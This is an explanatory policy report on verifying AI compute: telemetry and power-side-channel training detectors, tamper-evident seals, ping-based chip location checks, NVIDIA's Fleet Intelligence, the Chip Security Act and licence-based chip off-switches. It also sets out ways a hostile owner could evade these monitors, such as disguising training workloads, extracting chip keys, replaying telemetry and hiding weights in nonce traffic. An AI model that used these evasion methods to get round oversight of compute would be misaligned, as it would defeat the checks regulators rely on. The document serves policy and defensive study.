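| Nobody altered the hardware | Tamper-evident seals and inspections | No established system for AI chips |

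Small errors in the meters would hardly matter, because the total is well below the limit, but undeclared chips would matter much more. If two undeclared clusters of the same size had each done as much work on the model, the true total would be 1.2 × 10^26, even though every signed reading was correct.

For this reason, Shavit wants a directory that records who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. But a directory could not easily cover chips already sold, which numbered in the hundreds of thousands even then.

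### A claim about a test

It should be easier to prove that a developer tested a model as declared, because a test can run on a single server, if the model fits, and takes far less time than training. The developer could load the weights into a confidential virtual machine with a test program the inspector had approved. The processor's attestation would identify the program, and the program would output a signed result containing the model's score and a fingerprint of the weights. The inspector would learn the score without seeing the weights, and the setup could also hide the test questions from the developer.

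Existing hardware has most of the parts for this, at least where the developer would not physically attack the machine. Ansari also considers TEEs better suited to limited checks like this than to a full training run.

The result would apply only to the exact weights that the program tested. It would cover a public chatbot only if the servers running the chatbot attested that they had loaded weights with the same fingerprint. Any further training would change the fingerprint, so the developer would need to repeat the test. The inspector would also have to check for other models that the developer had not declared.

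### Watching from the outside

An inspector could instead infer what a chip is doing from physical signs such as its power use. The simplest way is to read measurements that the GPU already provides through NVIDIA's management software. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. They ran 1,404 tests on nine types of GPU and built a classifier to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, without access to the AI model or its data.

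The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training samples as training. If 100,000 GPUs were all serving chatbots and the rate stayed the same, it would flag around 3,000 of them every 30 seconds. An inspector would need to combine many readings or follow up with a more expensive check.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training as other work and retraining the classifier to recognise the disguises. The classifier caught nearly all training spread over several GPUs, even when it had not been trained on the disguise. It did worst against disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier, and it caught fewer than half the cases that used one of these methods.

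One argument is that physics gives the inspector an advantage, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a model. That would help only if the inspector knew how many tokens the chip had processed, since a GPU training on a few tokens can use as much energy as one answering questions with many.

The larger problem is that these readings pass through software, and an owner who controls that software could report false values or replay old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result holds only with three hardware protections: a way to read the counters that the owner cannot alter, signed readings with nonces, and secure boot for the monitoring program. The readings are more useful to a cloud company checking its customers, because the customers do not control the host. But in confidential mode the GPU's driver runs inside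 the customer's virtual machine, so the company would probably lose access to the readings.

A separate probe can monitor a chip without relying on the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because power draw drops briefly when the GPU updates the weights, a step limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic.

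Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, testing the classifier on each one after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, and between about half and nine-tenths for the hardest one, depending on the model. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the method would catch disguises that nobody has thought of yet. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, which would add a lot of time to a large run.

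These results come from a single GPU and from models with at most 21 billion parameters. Every training sample included at least one complete weight update. In a large run, updates can be more than five seconds apart, so the inspector might need longer recordings. A probe also requires access to the data centre, and someone has to make sure the owner does not move the probe or feed it a false signal.

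Both methods identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but not how many operations a run used or which model it produced. Distinguishing training from inference may also become less useful. Ansari notes that developers can now improve a model's abilities by giving it more computation when it answers, which a training detector would miss.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose using outside measurements in an accounting system. A developer would declare all its large jobs, and inspectors would rerun parts of them on a trusted cluster to check the declarations. Sensors in the data centre would estimate the total work the chips had done. If the declared jobs added up to much less than that, some work would be missing from the declarations. The accuracy of the sensors limits how much undeclared work this can detect. With a 10% margin of error, a developer could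 hide about 1,000 chips' worth of work in a data centre with 10,000 chips.

This is one of six "layers" of verification in their paper. Each layer could in principle check compliance with an agreement by itself, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Logs and attestations from the AI chips | The chips' suppliers may be untrustworthy |
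| Network taps | Traffic copied from the links between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power and other physical measurements, with partial reruns | Needs trusted clusters and better ways to detect faked jobs |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Questions to staff | Some people may lie without being caught |
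| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The chip's features could give the most detailed view, but Baker and colleagues expect all three technical layers to be evadable until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation. The paper covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a small group fine-tuning a dangerous model could escape most of the system.

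### When the owner is the adversary

The operator of an inspected machine may be trying to cheat, and may have years to work on it in private. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most chip security aims to protect users, while this kind of monitoring has to treat them as possible attackers. Shavit writes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation and firmware checks. TEE.fail has since shown that such attacks can be cheap on server processors.

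How much this matters depends on the chip's owner, and CNAS distinguishes three settings. In the mildest, owners spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid discovery, as a company facing fines might. In the second, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In the most hostile, they don't care whether anyone finds out. Existing features might be enough for the first setting, but CNAS concludes that they need hardening before anyone relies on them against a determined owner.

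The number of chips in a large run gives the inspector some protection, because each GPU has its own key and stealing one lets the owner forge reports for only that GPU. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically open and modify thousands of chips one at a time. This argument does not apply to attacks that work on many chips at once, such as exploiting a firmware flaw or adding a hidden function at the factory. Ansari considers supply-chain tampering the more serious threat from states.

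### Seals and inspections

If nobody can make a chip impossible to attack, the next best option may be to make attacks visible. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could succeed against it, and tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has tried. Tamper-evident hardware is much easier to build, and it can work against owners who want to appear honest, because a broken seal would reveal the tampering. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident chips may be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and Ansari reaches a similar conclusion from the IAEA's work on nuclear material.

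In Shavit's version, inspectors pick chips at random and either visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for physical damage. If the company with 100,000 chips had to modify all 4,030 that it used for the forbidden run, 56 random inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one modified chip.

Inspectors are far less likely to find a modified chip if the owner needs to modify only a few. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could secretly connect clusters that the owner had declared separate. If ten modified chips were enough, the same 56 inspections would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. Inspectors would have to examine the chips and switches that connect clusters much more closely than the rest.

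The seals would also have to cover more than the GPU. The TEE.fail equipment fits between the processor and its memory, so an owner might be able to remove it before an inspection without ever having touched the GPU. A seal around the whole server would help, but it would make repairs harder, and chips in large clusters fail regularly. The sealed enclosure would also have to let out a lot of heat. If it disabled the chips whenever it detected tampering, even rare false alarms could interrupt a training run on thousands of chips.

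Inspectors also find violations late. By the time they discover a broken seal, the developer may have finished the model and copied it elsewhere. Shavit proposes setting the threshold for concern at a fraction of the real limit and inspecting continuously, so that inspectors have a chance to catch a training run before it ends. A seal alone does not stop an owner who openly refuses inspections, although other parties could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

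### Whose keys does the inspector trust?

NVIDIA certifies its chips' identities and signs their firmware, so an inspector who relied on an on-chip meter would have to trust that NVIDIA had written the meter's firmware honestly. Shavit warns that a chip maker and an owner could work together on firmware that secretly skips the logging. The maker would also have to block older firmware that it signed before logging existed, because owners could otherwise reinstall it.

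This may be acceptable when the US government inspects an American developer, but it is much harder to accept between rival states. A Chinese inspector checking an American laboratory would depend on an American company that Washington could pressure, and American inspectors would have the same worry about chips designed in China.

Owners also have reason to worry about who controls these features. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen to encrypted calls. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because weaknesses in the technology could have led to leaks. Owners could similarly resist a monitoring system for AI chips if they suspected that it revealed more than the agreed facts.

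Shavit recommends open designs for the root of trust, such as Caliptra or Google's OpenTitan. Baker and colleagues consider it an open research problem to prove that finished chips match a published design. They also warn that existing chips may be too insecure to verify and need replacing. Rival states could add network taps and sensors to existing chips after examining these devices together, so neither side would have to depend entirely on the chip maker's keys.

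## Could a chip prove where it is?

US export rules depend on which country a chip is in, which is a simpler fact than what it computes. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a buyer in a permitted country can ship the chips on. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, though nobody knows exactly how many. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites analysts' estimates that more than a million downgraded NVIDIA chips have reached China through grey markets.

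US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report cited in Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*. The trackers help investigators build cases against smugglers, but they cover only shipments that authorities already suspect. A location check that used the security hardware in every chip could cover the rest and keep working for years after delivery.

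### Timing a signed reply

GPS works badly for locating chips in a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the satellite signals often can't get through the building's walls, and that a cheat can fake them. The main alternative is to measure how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back.

Suppose an exporter has sold a GPU to a company in Malaysia. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU signs the number with its own key, as it does when it attests its firmware, and returns the signature. The landmark checks the signature and notes the total time, T. Nothing travels faster than light, so the distance d between the landmark and the chip has an upper limit:

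d ≤ c × T / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. In 10 milliseconds, a signal can travel at most 3,000 km, or 1,500 km each way. Light moves about a third more slowly through glass fibre, so over ordinary cables the limit would be about 1,000 km each way. A regulator who suspects cheating should use the 1,500 km limit, because the owner might use a radio link, which carries signals at almost the speed of light.

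If the landmark is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds even at light speed. But it does not prove the chip is in Malaysia, since the 1,500-km circle also covers parts of Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. More landmarks narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside every circle. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that this method reveals neither the chip's exact location nor the data it is processing.

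Small delays matter much more near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip was not in China. If the chip took 5 milliseconds to sign, that alone would add 750 km to the limit on the chip's distance. A better design could have the chip return a few secret bits immediately and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

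Delay checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another news site. A signal can travel 32 km through fibre and back in about 0.3 milliseconds, so this accuracy requires a nearby landmark and almost no delay in the network or the chip. Even then, the check could not reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

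### Why a chip can seem farther away but not nearer

An owner can delay a reply by holding it or sending it through a distant computer. This makes the circle larger, and the chip may seem farther away than it is. But the owner cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light would allow. The owner also can't send it early, because the chip cannot sign the random number before receiving it.

According to CSIS, critics object that VPNs, proxies and artificial delays could fool a location check, especially when a state such as China controls the network. This is a real problem for systems that estimate distance from delay, because an owner could slow some replies more than others and shift the estimated position. It is much less of a problem for systems that use delay only to set an upper limit on distance, because added delay can only raise that limit. A smuggler in Shenzhen who added delay would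 find it even harder to pass the chip off as being in Malaysia.

Slow replies are weaker evidence of location than fast ones, because a chip in Malaysia with a congested connection could look the same as a chip in China. A missing reply is ambiguous too. CSIS points out that AI chips have no network connection of their own, that some data centres deliberately have no outside connection, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A smuggler could therefore keep a chip offline, and the regulator might mistake it for a spare.

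A fast reply shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. If an owner extracted a GPU's key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could use it to answer every challenge while the GPU worked in China. TEE.fail extracted a signing key from a server's processor, not from a GPU, and a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for each GPU.

The check also can't show who is using the chip. A chip in Singapore, to use CSIS's example, could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, arguing that Chinese users could otherwise get around the export limits through data centres in other countries. A location check would not help enforce that rule against a company that kept its chips in Malaysia and rented them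 to a banned customer.

### Comparing the ways to check

CSET judged the possible methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that physical inspections and delay checks, which it calls ping-based location verification, are the most feasible. CSET ranked them above other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail in their chips. Delay checks cost less than inspections and scale better to large numbers of chips, so CSET recommends using them routinely and sending inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

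| Method | What it can show | How a smuggler could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay check | The chip's key is within a certain distance of a landmark | Extract the key; keep the chip offline and invent a reason |
| Physical inspection | The chips are there on the day of the visit | Bring diverted chips back for the visit |
| Company declaration | The company is willing to say where its chips are | Lie |
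| Software report | What the server's software says about the chip | Alter the software or its readings |

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because owners could otherwise move things before the inspectors arrived. Declarations cost almost nothing and give investigators a statement they can later use against the company, but a smuggler who already uses false paperwork will probably sign a false declaration too.

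Delay checks seem affordable, although the estimates differ widely. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSIS gives a similar figure for the firmware update alone. It adds $25,000 a year for each landmark server, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers. At those prices, three years would cost roughly $8 million to $38 million. That is small compared with the more than $500 million that CSIS says it costs to design a leading AI GPU, but it excludes audits, legal work and staff to investigate suspicious results.

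CSET judges that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. False leads could take up much of the investigators' time. If 1% of 100,000 legally held chips failed to answer in a given month, investigators would have to separate 1,000 innocent cases from any actual smuggling.

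Measuring a chip's location also helps only if someone knows where the chip should be. CSET wants a single body to keep track of this, even when a chip changes hands several times. This could be the chip makers, a trusted third party or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker that ran them would be looking for violations among its own customers.

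Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method, in which machines sold together regularly check that they can still reach each other. This could catch a smuggler who removed a few servers from a data centre, but not one who moved the whole group.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has software that does part of this job, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 for customers with many GPUs. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the tool is free and open source. It gives customers an overview of their GPUs around the world, monitors the systems' health and uses cryptography to check the GPUs' integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that it uses server telemetry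 (readings a machine reports about itself) and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised locations.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, to use the tool, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites to check on chips after delivery.

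NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA did not say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

The signed part of the tool reportedly works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. But the H100 can also sign attestation reports, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* mentions demonstrations of delay checks on H100s, so the restriction probably comes from NVIDIA's software rather than the older hardware.

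Fleet Intelligence provides stronger evidence of a GPU's location if the GPU itself signs the timed challenge, because a fast reply then limits how far away the GPU can be. If the server's software answers the ping and the GPU's signature arrives separately, an owner could leave the server in Malaysia and forward the signature request to a GPU in China. Telemetry alone is even weaker evidence, because the operator controls the machine that reports it.

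The requirement could still deter smuggling, because a neocloud that resold its chips would have to explain why they had stopped reporting. Companies that want more chips also have a reason to cooperate. An executive at an American server supplier with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if that helped it get approval for GPUs.

### The Chip Security Act

Some members of Congress want to make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, this version covered advanced data-centre chips and would have required location verification within 180 days. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then have studied further features, such as protection against tampering, which could have become compulsory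 within two years.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version. The text that Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, company attestations and pings. Pings are the toughest option, and would require a GPU to signal its location when it came online. A company attestation appears to be a declaration by the company rather than a report signed by a chip. The Commerce Department could therefore comply with the Act without requiring new chip features.

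Supporters and critics disagree about who would choose the mechanism. The Heritage Foundation, which favours the bill, writes that companies would decide, while Rehman reads the March text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. CSET recommends starting with the companies' own choices, then letting BIS mandate the best methods after a testing period. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for the bill, says the Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says the Act does not require them.

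Supporters then tried to add the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version on 22 July 2026. In November, senators were considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

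The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Its announcement does not mention the Chip Security Act, but *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill includes it.

By 9 December, the Chip Security Act was in the defence bill but was not yet law. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that both chambers still had to hold their final votes and that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days. The article does not give the deadline or the permitted mechanisms in the negotiated text, which may differ from the March version.

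### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act, later said that NVIDIA had responded very differently in private. In an interview published by *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November, he said that NVIDIA's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that their reaction to the technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview.

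NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this account, so the account depends on the word of a politician who wants the bill to pass. CAIS Action Fund also states that NVIDIA agrees it can implement software-based location checks, but that is a campaigner's claim too.

NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence for Foster's account than either statement, because the company would probably not require a location tool that it thought could not work. But the trade group's objection covers more than NVIDIA. A check that works on Blackwell GPUs might not work on older chips or those of other makers, and a tool for cooperative customers does not have to withstand attacks by a smuggler with a laboratory. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further and argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale.

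CSIS raises two practical problems with the original bill. Major chip redesigns usually take two to three years, but the bill allowed only 180 days, and the necessary network of trusted servers did not yet exist. A firmware update would avoid the first problem. The March version gives companies more time and requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. These changes make it harder to argue that the requirements are impossible, but they also let the Commerce Department accept weak checks.

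Foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to Washington, an objection that better engineering would not answer. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20. The regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied that the chips had backdoors. CSIS warns that location requirements could strengthen such suspicions and push buyers towards non-US suppliers, whose chips a US location check would not cover.

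## Could a chip refuse unauthorised use?

China's regulator had asked NVIDIA about remote shutdown as well as location tracking. Researchers have published several designs for such an off-switch, intended mainly to enforce export rules or international agreements on AI.

None of these designs relies on sending the chip an order to stop, because the owner controls the chip's connections and could block the order. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip works while its licence is valid, and the authority turns it off by not issuing another. An H100 in confidential mode already refuses programs until someone sets it to "ready", but the customer controls that setting.

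| Design | New hardware | What it could refuse | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences checked by firmware | None on some chips | All work | Could get it in an update |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of small circuits inside each chip | All work | Cannot get it |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A second processor and a sealed enclosure | Specific kinds of work | Might get a weaker version |

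### Licences checked by firmware

In January 2024, CNAS proposed "operating licences" for AI chips, similar to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. A RAND paper from the same year described a version called offline licensing. As Ansari describes it, a GPU whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance, so a cluster of 100,000 unlicensed GPUs would still do the work of 1,000 licensed ones.

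*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a file containing the ID of one chip, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is part of the chip's firmware, so an owner cannot replace it without invalidating the maker's signature on that firmware.

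After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence in its own memory. It checks the regulator's signature and the chip ID, and makes sure the licence number is higher than any it has used. If the licence passes, the chip records the number, starts work and counts down the licence's allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about six days. The chip needs no network connection, because the owner can request licences in advance by email.

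Clock cycles are a crude measure, but they are enough for turning a chip on or off, so the design avoids the harder problem of counting the operations in a training run.

Storing the record of used licences is harder. If the owner could restore an older copy of the record, the chip would accept the same licence again. Fuses would prevent this because nobody can reset them, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. With 100 bits, one for each licence, a chip that lasted five years could use a new licence every 18 days. The chip would also lose the rest of its licence whenever it lost power, so 100 power cuts would use up every bit. The chip could instead require the regulator's permission each time it started, but an outage at the regulator could then delay a restart.

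Petrie concluded from an NVIDIA product brief that the H100 already has the essential security features, including protection against reinstalling old firmware. The passage Petrie quotes describes that protection for the firmware in the board's flash memory, but the GPU System Processor gets its main firmware from the driver. The licence check would therefore have to be somewhere an owner could not replace it with an older version.

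The firmware design would not stop every physical attack. For example, an owner might tamper with the wires that carry the meter's signals. Petrie hopes that such attacks would be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips.

### Thousands of small off-switches

A firmware check gives an attacker one main target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a small but necessary function, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would need to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

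When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random nonce and sends it to the authority through the chip's owner. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops performing operations when the allowance reaches zero.

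The signature check takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most:

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The blocks would therefore take up little space, though Petrie warns that fitting thousands of them between a chip's other circuits could complicate its layout.

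The main design stores no secrets on the chip. The chip's public key can't be used to sign licences, so an attack like TEE.fail would find no signing key to steal. Reusing an old licence would not work either. A million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, would use about 3.7 × 10^13 licences over five years at two licences per block per day. A 128-bit nonce has 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matched any old one would be about 1 in 10^25.

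Having many blocks helps less against a design flaw, because every copy would share it. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several independent designs, including one that does not use cryptography. In the non-cryptographic design, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and a nonce selects 50 of them. With monthly licences and some restarts, the block might use 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request, and trying all 2^25 combinations of the rest at one guess per second would take just over a year.

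The nonces could create a new security problem for data centres that limit outgoing data. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per request, which is consistent with a chip that has roughly 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the nonces would total 160 kilobytes. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, each making two requests a day, would send out 32 gigabytes of random-looking data daily, and an attacker might be able to hide stolen weights in it.

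The built-in public key also cannot be changed, so anyone who stole the authority's private key could license every affected chip for the rest of its life. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

### Refusing only some kinds of work

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic a response to many threats, because it also stops unrelated work on the same system. The paper proposes hardware that slows AI work gradually.

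A chip could also refuse to join a large cluster. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a scheme in which chips could exchange data at high speed only within a limited group. Ansari cites a proposed limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group, a tiny fraction of NVLink's speed. But startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, so slow links may not prevent large training runs for long.

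Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could enforce more specific rules using a guarantee processor sealed in the same enclosure as the AI chip. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the system erases the chip's secret keys. It could also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently.

Suppose several countries ban training runs above 10^26 operations. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to its results, showing how many operations had gone into them. The next chip would add its own operations to the total. If a developer tried to merge two sets of weights that had each taken 6 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, and the processor would block the merge. Splitting one long run into several shorter ones wouldn't avoid the limit either, because the count would stay with the weights.

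This only works if every important input has an accurate receipt. Petrie and colleagues say that preventing developers from passing off earlier computation as training data is still an open problem, though they expect to find a solution.

The same processor could require safety tests during training, or allow a model to move only to other approved chips. An owner could also commit to a rule that they couldn't cancel for a fixed period. Two rival countries could take turns doing this with a few of their chips at a time, so neither would have to commit all its chips first. The processor might block the chip unless it received a regular update, for example every three months. This would let the parties change the rules without replacing the hardware.

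No design can enforce a rule that depends on what someone does with a chip's output. A chip used to look for flaws in a computer system cannot detect whether its owner plans to fix or exploit them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies licences to AI agents, similarly leaves an authority outside the chip to decide whether harm occurred.

### What anyone has built

The best-known demonstration controlled access to an AI model on an ordinary Intel processor. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, built it with the start-up Mithril Security in November 2023. They called the project AIGovTool, according to Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*.

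The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration in which a company lends a model to a borrower, who runs it on their own machine. Intel's SGX technology isolates the model so the borrower cannot copy the weights. The lender receives trustworthy reports on how much the borrower uses the model and can shut the model down remotely. The developers published the code but warned that it was not ready for real use because ordinary processors run AI models too slowly and some hardware attacks still needed fixes.

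The demonstration showed that software in a protected area can enforce a lender's terms, but not that a chip can refuse unauthorised work, since the borrower could still run other programs on the same processor. The demonstration's protection also looks weaker since the WireTap attack on SGX. A borrower who extracted a signing key in the same way might be able to imitate the protected area and obtain the weights.

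Later prototypes have mostly checked claims about AI models. Petrie and colleagues cite one that tests a model while hiding its weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. He also found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run.

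### How long it would take

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chip company could build a proof of concept for firmware licences in three months and a more robust version in six. He thought this would be simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to detect one particular kind of work.

More secure hardware would take much longer. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years of development, and Ansari cites a further four years for enough of the new chips to spread. A project started in January 2027 would therefore reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated during those years, which would make it harder to get every important manufacturer to take part.

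Chips without the new hardware would keep working in the meantime. Governments could order owners to install firmware licences, or make the update a condition of buying more chips. Owners could then use attestation to prove they had installed it. This might work for a large cloud company, but a smuggler who already had the chips would have no reason to install an update that could disable them.

Old chips may not become harmless either. CNAS notes that better algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given AI capability, so the same chips can produce more dangerous models over time.

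*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes options for modifying existing chips and servers. One would use a server's network controller as the guarantee processor. Early versions might have to rely on simple locks, seals and cameras, so they would suit owners who mostly wanted to comply.

### The case for refusal

Supporters hope licences would make export rules stricter for smugglers and looser for other buyers. The US restricts chips by performance and destination because officials often can't tell who has a chip after its sale. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. With licences, those chips would have stopped working soon after the regulator discovered the fraud. But until then, the smuggler could have kept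 applying for licences in the Malaysian company's name, so the regulator would still need inspections or location checks.

A licence could also make it safer to sell chips to customers whom the rules now exclude. In October 2023, the Commerce Department asked for technical ways to limit the training of dangerous models, and suggested that chips with such limits could be exempt from some controls. Chip companies might therefore gain customers by adding a feature they would otherwise resist.

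*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that it may be more practical to apply safeguards where people run a model, because anyone can copy the weights once a developer publishes them. Gomes thinks this could allow poorer countries to keep using open models. These safeguards would do little about small models that run on consumer hardware, which most of these proposals would not cover.

The main attraction for international agreements is that a chip can prevent a violation that inspectors might discover too late. Petrie and colleagues add that threats of punishment may not deter terrorists or very powerful states.

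They also use a simple model to argue that such an agreement could last. It would be stable if a country that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, if uncontrolled development carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if countries valued winning at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. These figures are close to the break-even point. If staying in the agreement is worth 1, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing, breaking it is worth about:

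0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01

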